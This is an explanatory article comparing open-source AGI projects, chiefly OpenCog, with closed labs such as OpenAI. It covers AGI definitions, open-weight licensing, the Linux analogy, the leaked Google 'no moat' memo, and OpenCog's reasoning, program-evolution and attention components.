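# Open-source collaborative projects and closed corporate labs in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence

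## What separates an open AGI project from a closed lab?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. In 2008 the researcher Ben Goertzel and a group of collaborators published the code of OpenCog, an open project that invited academics, professionals and hobbyists to help build one, much as programmers around the world had written the Linux operating system. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by contrast, are closed labs that keep their strongest models, code and methods private and sell access to the results.

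### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" came into use in the early 2000s. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces it to researchers who felt that "artificial intelligence" had stretched to cover chess programs and spam filters, and who needed a title for a book about the field's original goal. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" for the book, which Goertzel co-edited. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military technology. The goal was out of fashion when the book was being prepared. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Goertzel on how colleagues reacted to any talk of real thinking machines: "people thought you were a nutcase."

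AGI is now a fashionable goal, and its definitions have multiplied. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that this definition does not include consciousness, emotion or human-like thinking. Google DeepMind grades systems against people who are skilled at a task. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI on this scale beats the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, while an "expert" one beats 90% of skilled people.

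*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult, using a method adapted from intelligence testing. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, and a total score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

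Some people reject the idea of AGI as a future goal. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people.

These differences became acute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the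 next. The organisers had warned that even a full score would not be proof of AGI. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work.

More test results may not end the argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares "intelligence" to the words that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested. Such words both describe and praise, so competent speakers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the word applies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds a commercial reason, since many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models. Anyone who claims that one project is closer to AGI than another therefore needs to say how they are measuring it. Brockman said of Astra, "I do think we're there." Goertzel, who had been using the same model, told Musser that it works faster than Goertzel can but lacks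 a creative spark.

### Open source and open development

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Linux is the usual example. Its kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware, accepts only code under a licence compatible with the GNU General Public License, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction*. That licence requires anyone who distributes an altered version to supply its source code on the same terms, so no company can distribute a closed version of Linux. A group that dislikes the project's direction can copy the code and start a separate version, called a fork.

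Open development means doing the work in public, where outsiders can help design and code the software. A company could write a program privately and then publish the finished code, which would be open source without open development. Linux has both, at a scale that few projects approach. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 2,141 developers and 14,344 sets of changes in one ten-week release cycle, and 333 of those developers had never contributed before.

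Few contributors to the Linux kernel seem to be hobbyists. In the release Corbet analyzed, Intel's staff supplied 11.1% of the changes and Google's 7.7%, while people with no employer supplied 3.9%. Another 9.8% came from people whose employers, if any, Corbet did not know. Maintainers, who each look after a part of the kernel, decide which changes go in, and large companies employ many of them. Meta's staff wrote only 2.6% of the changes in that release but gave 11.8% of the approvals for other people's work. So anyone who proposes to build AGI the way programmers built Linux is copying a project that at least 227 employers support, in most cases because they use Linux or sell hardware that runs it.

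### Two kinds of machine

The comparison with Linux fits OpenCog fairly well, because OpenCog is mostly code that people write. It is a cognitive architecture, a design for a mind made of separate parts, such as memory, reasoning and attention, that work together. Programmers write each part and the rules for exchanging information between them, which OpenCog does through a shared store of knowledge called the AtomSpace. A contributor can in principle improve the reasoning component on an ordinary computer without changing the rest. Getting the parts to work well together is difficult, because a change to one can disrupt the others.

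A large language model, by contrast, acquires its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry through training rather than from rules written by hand. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, which start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is large when *p* is close to 0 and almost zero when *p* is close to 1. The software calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the penalty, changes the weights slightly, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the network further to answer questions and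 carry out tasks.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. For a network that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. About two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections to the weights. Training a network of 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what a leading data-centre chip of 2023 managed in practice, would need about 475 years. Five thousand such chips would need about five weeks and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $8 million.

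That covers one successful run of a model much smaller than the largest. Developers also pay for failed runs and many earlier experiments. The chips have to exchange their corrections constantly, so companies put them side by side in one building with very fast connections. A volunteer therefore can't do a small piece of this work at home as easily as a Linux contributor can write a driver.

### The parts of openness

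Anyone with Linux's source code can rebuild the program, but outsiders need more than the published code to rebuild a language model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a trained model: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and even the type of chip. Someone who has only the finished weights cannot reproduce the model or check that the developer trained it as described.

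An AI developer can publish its code, weights, training data or research in any combination, and can publish all four while giving outsiders no part in decisions. The most common combination among companies is called open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the data and training code are public. Users can run such a model on their own machines and train it further, but they inherit choices that they cannot inspect. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) makes this point with a figure from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads.

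People disagree about whether open-weight models should be called "open source." The Open Source Initiative (2024), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released a definition for AI in October 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must therefore release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer can withhold data that it cannot legally share.

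Volunteers tested existing models against the Open Source Initiative's definition. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, among the models that passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, two of the best-known downloadable models of 2023, failed.

Meta, which had advertised Llama as open source, rejected the new OSI definition. OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that "there is no single open source AI definition" and reports the spokesperson's view that older definitions do not fit present-day models. Other companies have given up the label. Willison, a programmer who tracks model licences, observes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI consistently calls its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 "open weight". The model's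 licence requires a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million in a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

Other critics think the definition is too lax. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that at least 20 organisations endorsed it, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation. But the security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition terrible because, for a neural network, "the training data is the source code" (quoted in FOSS Force, 2025). The Software Freedom Conservancy also rejects treating data as something separate that a developer may withhold from an open-source system. Hatta reports that some members of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, would refuse to distribute most models that meet the definition.

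The Open Source Initiative replies that people who adapt a model mostly work from its weights and training code, and seldom need the original data. It adds that requiring all the data would shut open developers out of fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing it, and leave them a tiny niche. This is a fair answer for people who want to adapt an existing model, but a weaker one for those who want to compete with its developer by building the next one, and they matter most in a contest to reach AGI. If they have only the weights, they depend on whatever the company chooses to release.

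The table shows where OpenCog and three language models stand on each part. OLMo is fully open, Kimi K3 is open-weight, and GPT-6 Astra comes from a closed lab.

| | Code | Weights | Training data | Research | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog | Public, open-source licence | No single trained network | No single training set | Papers and books on the design | Outsiders can propose and write code; Goertzel set most of the design |
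| OLMo | Public, for training and running | Downloadable | Public where the law allows, otherwise described | Public | The institute's staff |
| Kimi K3 | Enough to run the model | Downloadable, with limits on large hosting businesses | Private | What the company chooses to publish | The company |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | Private | Private | What the company chooses to publish | The company |

OLMo is open in everything except decision-making. Outsiders can take it apart and rebuild it, but they have no vote on what the Allen Institute for AI trains next. OpenCog's founders wanted outsiders to take part while the design was still changing, which is more ambitious and harder to organise.

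### People, money, computing power and direction

How far an open project or a closed lab can go depends largely on four things, two of which are people and money. An open project can draw on anyone with the skill and interest, but it cannot make them stay. Of 5,424 developers who first contributed to Linux between 2019 and mid-2022, Corbet found that 36% never appeared in a second release. A closed lab can hire only a limited number of people, but it pays them to work full time on what it needs. Open projects have a harder time getting money because they give away what a lab sells. The Open Source Initiative cites a Mozilla estimate that open models handle 20% of usage and collect 4% of the revenue.

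Money buys computing power, which matters far more to a project that trains large networks than to one whose members write code. Open projects and closed labs also differ in who picks the design and who can abandon it. A lab's managers can move hundreds of engineers to a new approach in a week, while the leaders of an open project have to persuade people who are free to ignore them or leave with a copy of the code.

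## Why did some researchers expect an open project to overtake a well-funded lab?

In early 2016, Goertzel and four co-authors published an article and a petition in favour of open AI development. Many readers objected that AGI would be so profitable that large companies would buy any small group that made a breakthrough. Goertzel responded in March with *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on the personal blog The Multiverse According to Ben, arguing that an open project might move faster than the companies and build something better.

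### Goertzel's case

Goertzel's first premise was that some people are not for sale, either because they are already rich, like the founders of OpenAI, or because they are "crazy / idealistic", like the people behind OpenCog. If such people make enough early progress, they can start an open movement, which "may beat the big tech companies" if it grows fast enough. Goertzel did not say how much progress would be enough, or how fast the movement would have to grow.

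OpenAI turned out to be a poor example. It was three months old at the time, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes OpenAI's co-chair Sam Altman as expecting that its superhuman AI would "just be open source and useable by everyone". Goertzel noted on another web page that OpenAI had not committed to long-term openness. It has since become a closed lab without a rival buying it, which shows that founders who refuse to sell can still change their minds about publishing.

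Goertzel also argued that outsiders would do better work than a company's staff. He conceded in the post that commercial software usually has a more polished user interface, but he thought that writing an AGI was more like writing an operating-system kernel or a machine-learning library, which takes deep technical expertise and is the kind of work open projects do well. A small elite team that wants to work alone can fork the open code and build on what everyone else has done. In companies, commercial goals lead researchers to overlook promising ideas. Goertzel expected an openly built AGI to be more robust and intelligent as a result, and also more likely to benefit people in general.

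*Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a petition by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, claimed that no company or government lab can match the range of cultures, backgrounds and expertise in a large open project such as Linux. They expected this variety to produce a system that copes better with complicated situations, and cited the success of Linux, the internet and science as evidence. They also admitted that closed AI development had far more money, computing power and staff, and hoped the petition would help to change that.

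The diversity claim is weak because it assumes that an open project will be large. Linux attracts more than 2,000 developers for each release, but an open project with thirty may be less diverse than the research department of one big company.

### Many readers, shallow bugs

The idea that a crowd can write better software than a company owes a lot to the programmer Eric Raymond. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), he compared most commercial software to a cathedral, which a small group builds in seclusion and unveils when finished. Linux was more like a bazaar. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, took contributions from anyone and in 1991 sometimes released more than one version in a day. Raymond had believed that anything as complex as an operating system needed the cathedral method, and he wanted to know why Linux had not failed.

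Raymond's answer was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough users read and test the code, somebody will soon find the cause of almost any fault, and somebody (often another person) will see how to fix it. If each reader has a 1% chance of spotting a particular bug, ten readers will all miss it about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but five hundred will all miss it less than 1% of the time.

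This calculation assumes that one reader's chance of missing the bug does not depend on another's. Raymond had reason to think this is roughly true of a large open project, because its users run the program in different ways and bring different tools to the problem. People who trained together in one lab are more likely to miss the same bugs. Adding bug-hunters also requires much less extra communication than adding people to a project usually does, because they need to talk to the person who coordinates the fixes but seldom to each other.

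Raymond predicted from this that closed companies would lose to communities that could spend far more skilled time on a problem, since "no closed-source developer can match the pool of talent" behind Linux. Goertzel made much the same prediction about AGI in 2016.

But Raymond also said that before an open project can attract volunteers, it needs a program that already runs, however badly, and looks as if it could become good. An AGI project has trouble supplying one. Volunteers can test and improve a program in the bazaar style, but they can hardly start one that way. Torvalds took the design of Linux from Unix, a much older operating system, and began by reusing code and ideas from Minix, a small Unix-like system. Raymond doubted that Linux would have been so stable if Torvalds had attempted fundamental innovations at the same time.

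Nobody has a working AGI to copy. It is also harder to say what counts as a bug in an AGI than in a kernel, where everyone can agree that a crash means something is wrong. If an unfinished AGI reasons badly, the cause may be a coding error or a mistaken theory of reasoning, and a thousand people reading the code may not be able to tell which.

Microsoft staff made a related objection in two internal memos that leaked in the late 1990s. They described Linux as "chasing taillights", meaning that an open project can catch up with an existing product but can't lead. Raymond replied that open communities had produced the Emacs text editor and the World Wide Web without anyone to follow. He argued that new ideas come from individuals and that neither companies nor crowds can produce them on demand. An individual with a good idea can gather collaborators quickly in an open community, while an employee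 first has to persuade a chain of managers. This version of the argument is the most encouraging for OpenCog, which had one main designer and was meant to attract a community around the design, but it works only if the design is good.

### What AGI might be made of

Whether having many contributors helps depends on what kind of system AGI turns out to be. Goertzel's post contrasts a large combination of different components with a small, simple design that gives a huge advantage to anyone who "knows the trick".

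Goertzel expected AGI to combine components that did different jobs in different ways, so there would be work for many kinds of specialist. An academic group or a few enthusiasts could maintain a component that companies ignored because it earned nothing. A company could in principle hire an equally varied workforce, but Goertzel thought none could afford first-rate teams for the less important components. He also expected the work to take years, during which employees who changed jobs would take a closed lab's secrets with them, so the lab would gain little from secrecy.

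OpenCog is a combination of this kind, so Goertzel's forecast about who would win and his technical design depend on the same assumption. Evidence against that assumption is evidence against both.

If AGI depends on one simple method, a crowd is much less useful. Many people trying different things may find the method sooner, but whoever finds it can keep it secret and pull ahead. Goertzel accepted that in this case there was "a reasonable argument for keeping this trick secret", provided one trusts the people who have it.

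The software developer Charles Simon wrote in *Why the future of AI is open source* (2020) that AGI "will almost certainly be open source", partly because nobody knows the right algorithm and openness encourages experiments. Simon also estimated that 75 megabytes of code might be enough to represent a newborn's brain, since the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information and perhaps a tenth of it specifies the brain. Simon thought that one development team could write this much code. That does little to support the case for open AGI, because a company's team could write it too, and the size of the open community would not matter much. The estimate also leaves out the years of learning after birth, and someone would have to pay for the machine's equivalent.

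A simple method might also need an enormous amount of computing power, and then money would decide the race. The blogger Scott Alexander came close to this view in a Slate Star Codex post in December 2015, soon after OpenAI's launch. He suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles, enough for an AI about as clever as a cow. They could then reach human intelligence by raising the number of simulated neurons, and go beyond it by multiplying that number by ten. Alexander was concerned about safety. He assumed that a careless person would have a supercomputer, and concluded that if the principles were public, that person could run them before anyone had made them safe.

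Bill Hibbard, a retired University of Wisconsin scientist who helped write the petition, disputed this. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), he argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only "a small number of institutions" have. He also doubted that adding neurons would be as easy as adding a zero. Among mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 10,000, the number of links separating one neuron from another stays at about 2.6, because each neuron in a larger brain has more connections. If machines have to work the same way, each extra neuron needs more computing resources than the last.

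Hibbard also expected early leaders to increase their advantage, because a more intelligent AI earns more money, which buys more intelligence. The result would be "a few large AIs". This premise makes it harder to argue that a volunteer movement could overtake the companies, and Hibbard did not predict that one would. Hibbard wanted openness mainly so that the public could see what the few powerful institutions were doing, and hoped that public opinion would make the best developers unwilling to work on secret projects. Hibbard and Goertzel co-wrote the petition but had different reasons for signing it, and only Goertzel's implied that an open project could win the race.

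So far, language models fit Hibbard's premise better than Goertzel's. The basic training method is public and takes a paragraph to describe, but a single training run costs millions of dollars even for a model well below the largest. The most capable general systems have come from the organisations that could afford the most computing power. This doesn't settle what AGI will require. Goertzel can still argue that language models lack something that only a combination of methods will supply, and the labs' products already contain a good deal of other software.

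### How far the comparison with Linux goes

Linux did overtake richer competitors. *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) reports that Linux runs on 4 billion Android devices, more than 200 million servers and all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers. Goertzel was right that an open project can beat large companies at a difficult technical task.

Most of the people who achieved this were on a company's payroll. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Survey Confirms Professionalism of Linux Kernel* describes an early survey in which 70 to 95% of developers were already paid for their work, when about 1,000 developers worked on each version. By the figures in Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026), company staff and paid consultants still made about 84% of the changes, counting everyone whose employer Corbet could not identify as a volunteer.

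Goertzel wrote that many of the individuals behind Linux were too idealistic for big companies to buy. He may be right, but the companies could hire Linux's developers without buying Linux, and they left the code open because a good free kernel was worth more to them than a private one.

It is less clear that companies would support an open AGI project as they have supported Linux. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that a firm can profit from giving something away if this makes another of its products more valuable. Intel sells processors, and people have more reason to buy them if Linux runs well on them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the AI itself, so they would be giving away their main product. Companies that make chips or rent out computers have more reason to support an open AGI, since it could increase demand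 for what they sell.

The licence that prevents closed versions of Linux would protect an open AGI less well, because it requires only those who distribute the software to share their changes. A lab could run an improved version on its own servers and sell access to it without sharing the improvements. The lab could also read the open project's papers and code without publishing anything in return.

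Openness could speed up AI research without helping the open project to win, because its rivals can read what it publishes. Bostrom judged that a developer who chooses to be more open plausibly speeds up progress in the field, especially in theoretical work, although the effect is uncertain. A rule that forced every developer to be open might also speed up progress, but it might slow it down, because firms would earn less from new ideas and might invest less in finding them.

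Raymond's account of what limits open projects is the part of his argument that has held up least well for AI. He wrote that in a world of cheap PCs, "the only really limiting resource is skilled attention", and that open projects die because their developers lose interest, hardly ever for lack of machines. This still describes kernel programming and work on OpenCog fairly well, but a project that trains large neural networks can have plenty of skilled and interested people and still be unable to pay for a training run.

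AI is now also changing how much attention a project can get. Programmers have begun to label Linux changes that they wrote with the help of AI. Corbet found the label on only 31 changes in version 7.0, released in April 2026, though many people who should have added it probably did not. For version 7.2, released that summer, OMG! Ubuntu (2026) puts the figure at roughly 5%. Techstrong IT reports that Torvalds attributes the growing number of late changes to AI tools and calls it the "new normal". If AI models can find bugs, a closed lab can pay for some of the scrutiny that Raymond expected from a large group of testers and developers, by running thousands of copies of its best model on code that no outsider sees. Open projects can use the same tools, but usually have less money to run them.

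### "We have no moat"

The argument reappeared inside Google in 2023, this time about language models. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 May, reproduced a leaked internal memo. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. A moat is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, and that open-source developers were "lapping us".

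Sernau's evidence came from the six weeks after somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had announced in February 2023 in sizes up to 65 billion parameters. The leak let outsiders experiment with a capable model, and the memo lists what they did.

| Date in 2023 | What outsiders did with LLaMA or similar models | Training cost in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Trained it to follow instructions, within hours, on one gaming graphics card | Not given |
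| 18 March | Ran it at a usable speed on a MacBook, storing each weight in only 4 bits | None |
| 19 March | Released Vicuna, which GPT-4, acting as judge, rated about level with Google's chatbot Bard | $300 |
| 3 April | Released Koala, which users liked at least as much as ChatGPT in over half of comparisons | $100 |
| 15 April | Released Open Assistant, which won 48.3% of comparisons with ChatGPT | Not given |

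Much of this depended on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, an inexpensive way to train an existing model further. A network stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary further training may change all 25 million numbers in a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, for example. LoRA leaves the matrix as it is and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, one 5,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 5,000, which together contain only 80,000 numbers. Training so few numbers takes far less memory, and people can share the small file that results.

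These corrections can also build on each other. One person can teach the model to follow instructions and another can then add dialogue, without repeating the original training. Sernau concluded that many people improving small models every few days would overtake a company that retrained a giant model from scratch. According to the memo, outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Like Goertzel, he thought secrecy was futile because researchers kept leaving for competitors.

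The cost comparison left out the most expensive step. The $100 or $300 covered only the last stage of training, after Meta had paid for the rest. The memo also mentions models that were not based on LLaMA, but Cerebras, a chip company, trained them. The quality tests were weak too. Sernau called the method behind Vicuna's result "suspect", and users who compare two chatbot answers may be judging style as much as ability.

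Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with the memo. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that it was genuine but rejected its conclusions, according to The Verge's *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting piece of writing about language models in some time.

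Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, thought events had proved Sernau right. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through problems. In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025) wrote that the closed labs' lead had shrunk to 24 hours. His main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face imitated it within a day, though Zemlin conceded that the imitation was "not yet comparable". He also cited a Stanford experiment in which a model nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics after 26 minutes of training that cost $30. That figure left out the cost of the model the researchers started from, which Zemlin acknowledged was much higher. Sernau's memo had also left out the cost of the starting model.

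By late 2026, Sernau's observation that individuals can adapt a capable model cheaply has held up well, but the larger forecasts have not. Sernau expected people not to pay for restricted models once free ones were comparable, yet by the Mozilla estimate in the previous section, closed models still have most of the usage and nearly all the revenue. Sernau also warned that giant models were slowing Google down, and recommended more attention to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models of 2026, is about five times as large as the Google model that Sernau thought too cumbersome.

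Sernau's boldest prediction was that open alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it became more open. OpenAI still keeps its strongest models private, and the best downloadable models remain some months behind the best closed ones. The downloadable models come mainly from companies rather than from a movement like the one Goertzel imagined. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, points out that these companies could stop releasing their best models whenever they like. Siegel, a computer scientist and investor, wants open AI to succeed but accepts that the contest to build the largest models "may well stay with the giants". Siegel proposes that governments, companies and charities pay for the computing power that open researchers lack.

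## What was OpenCog designed to do?

Raymond thought an open project needs a running program before it can attract volunteers. OpenCog had part of one because Goertzel's company, Novamente, had spent several years privately building a system that combined logical reasoning, program evolution, attention and pattern mining. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the company published large parts of the code in 2008. Volunteers therefore joined a project whose main ideas were already in place.

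OpenCog is the software for building the full design, which Goertzel calls CogPrime, though it can also be used for other designs. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) argued that a finished CogPrime would plausibly reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a rich enough world. It would start out like a child, controlling a robot or a character in a virtual world, and people would teach it by example, reward, correction and conversation. Goertzel also warned that programmers had implemented only part of the design.

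CogPrime has six kinds of memory, each with its own method.

| Kind of memory | Example | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Ducks are birds | Probabilistic Logic Networks |
| Procedures | How to fetch a ball | MOSES, with a simpler search for easy problems |
| Episodes | What happened yesterday | An internal simulation of the world |
| Sensations | What a ball looks like | DeSTIN, a layered pattern-recognition network |
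| Attention | Which facts matter at the moment | Economic attention allocation |
| Goals | Pleasing the teacher | Probabilistic Logic Networks and economic attention allocation together |

### The AtomSpace

These methods share the AtomSpace, which holds knowledge as a graph, a network of points called nodes and connections called links. OpenCog's developers call both atoms. One node might stand for the concept "duck" and another for "bird", and a link between them records that ducks are birds. OpenCog's *Atom types* explains that the AtomSpace can hold only one node of a given type and name. Every algorithm that deals with ducks therefore uses the same node and can find whatever the other algorithms have attached to it.

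Unlike an edge in an ordinary graph, a link can connect more than two nodes or connect to other links. To record that Alice believes ducks are birds, a program links "Alice" to the existing link between "duck" and "bird". Programs can also be atoms, so in principle one algorithm can inspect or rewrite another.

Each atom has its own table of values. *Getting Oriented & Basic Concepts*, an introduction for programmers, compares the AtomSpace to a database in which every record can have different columns. Two of the values, strength and confidence, show how much the system should rely on a statement. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008) define strength as a probability and confidence as a number from 0 to 1 that measures how certain that probability is. If the strength is 0.6, a confidence of 1 means that the probability is definitely 0.6, while a confidence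 of 0 means that the 0.6 is meaningless.

Algorithms search the AtomSpace with a pattern matcher written by the developer Linas Vepstas. A program gives the matcher a pattern with blanks, such as "X is a bird and X eats fish", and the matcher returns every set of atoms that fits.

### Reasoning with uncertain facts

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is OpenCog's reasoning system. It reads statements from the AtomSpace, combines them to infer a new one, and writes the result back as a link with its own strength and confidence. Its designers wanted it to handle inferences with billions of premises.

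PLN's basic rule is deduction. If the system knows how many As are Bs and how many Bs are Cs, the rule estimates how many As are Cs:

s(AC) = s(AB)·s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))·(s(C) − s(B)·s(BC))/(1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the probability that an A is a B, and s(B) is the share of all the things under consideration that are Bs. The part before the plus sign covers the As that are Bs, and the rest covers the As that are not.

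Suppose a nature reserve has 1,000 animals, of which 300 are birds and 400 can fly, so s(B) = 0.3 and s(C) = 0.4. Ninety percent of the birds can fly, so s(BC) = 0.9. Birds make up 80% of the animals at the reserve's pond, so s(AB) = 0.8. What share of the pond animals can fly?

The birds at the pond contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The reserve has 270 birds that fly, so the other 130 fliers must be among its 700 non-birds, about 18.6% of which can therefore fly. Non-birds make up 20% of the pond's animals, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.186, or about 0.037. The total is 0.757, and PLN would record that about 76% of the pond animals can fly.

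This answer assumes that living at the pond makes a bird neither more nor less likely to fly, and that the same is true of the animals that are not birds. The assumption would fail badly if the reserve kept all 30 of its flightless birds at the pond. If 100 animals live there, the true share of fliers could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

Goertzel and colleagues justify the formula by proving that it gives the average result across every possible choice of sets A, B and C that fits the known numbers, treating each choice as equally likely. The formula is therefore a sensible guess when nobody knows how A and C are related, but it can be badly wrong when they are related in a way the system has missed.

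PLN also has a deduction formula that does not assume independence. It treats things as points in a space where similar things are close together, and assumes that each concept covers a round region. The version in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* by Goertzel (2024) gives 0.72 for the pond. Goertzel calls the round regions a crude assumption, but says independence is "arguably even more crude" because it treats concepts as random combinations of features.

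The system also needs figures such as s(B), which depend on context. Goertzel points out that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but much less probable in a discussion of the cosmos. In most contexts the system would have to infer these figures because it could not observe them directly.

PLN can also reverse a statement using Bayes' rule, a standard probability formula. If 80 of the 100 pond animals are birds and the reserve has 300 birds, then 80/300, or about 27%, of the birds live at the pond. PLN can combine this step with deduction to generalise from examples. If ducks live at the pond and ducks fly, other pond animals might fly too. It can also infer possible explanations, such as that an animal which swims may be a duck, since ducks swim. These conclusions are less secure than ordinary deductions because they can be false even when the premises are certain.

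Confidence usually falls as a chain of reasoning gets longer. One approximation multiplies the confidences of the premises, so two premises at 0.9 give a conclusion at 0.81, and ten give one at about 0.35. PLN more often uses a detailed measure that combines a range with a probability, such as a 90% chance that the estimate will lie between 0.5 and 0.7 after ten more observations.

The system can use these formulas to combine two statements, but not to choose which two to combine. If it has 20 possible next steps at each stage, there are 3.2 million chains of five steps. Goertzel and colleagues call this by far the hardest part of building PLN, since "the search trees expand unacceptably fast". They decided PLN needed other, non-probabilistic algorithms to narrow the search.

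### Evolving small programs

MOSES, short for Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search, looks for a short program that does a job well. It takes a set of examples or some other way of scoring programs and outputs the best program it finds, which the system can store as atoms.

For example, the system might have records of 100 mornings at the pond, showing whether it was cold, whether it was windy, whether a visitor brought bread and whether the ducks came ashore. MOSES might start with the one-word program "bread", which predicts the ducks' behaviour correctly on 70 mornings. It tries small changes and finds that "bread and not windy" is right on 85. It then tries more changes to that program.

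Many programs that look different do the same thing. "Bread and (bread or cold)" always gives the same answer as "bread", so MOSES rewrites it as "bread" to avoid testing both. It can also build a statistical model of what the best programs have in common and use it to choose which programs to try next. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) explains that MOSES divides its programs into separate populations, each grown from one starting program. This makes the whole search less likely to settle on a mediocre program.

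### Deciding what to process

An AtomSpace can hold millions of atoms, far more than the algorithms can consider at once. Economic attention allocation therefore gives every atom two amounts of an artificial currency. Ikle', Pitt and colleagues explain in *Economic Attention Networks* that short-term importance affects how much processor time an atom receives, and long-term importance affects whether it stays in memory.

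The system gives atoms currency when it uses them to reach its goals, and charges them rent for the resources they take up. In *Economic Attention Allocation*, the OpenCog developer ferrouswheel specifies that the total amount of currency stays the same, so one atom can become more important only if others become less so. Posts by OpenCog developers on Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, describe the programs that do this. One pays wages on every cycle. Another passes short-term importance between atoms along Hebbian links, which connect atoms that tend to be important at the same time, and a third updates the strength of those links.

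If PLN has been reasoning about the pond, for example, some of the importance of "pond" spreads to "duck". PLN then considers statements about ducks before statements about hydrogen. If this reduces the 20 possible steps at each stage to three, the number of five-step chains falls from 3.2 million to 243. But the useful chain may be among those the system never examines.

### Reading sentences

OpenCog's language tools turn English sentences into atoms that PLN can reason about. They use Link Grammar, an older parser from Carnegie Mellon University. Its dictionary lists the connections each word can make to its left and right. In "The cat chased a mouse", "chased" needs a subject on its left and can take an object on its right. "Cat" and "mouse" each need a word such as "the" or "a" on their left. The parser accepts a sentence if it can join all the words without any connections crossing.

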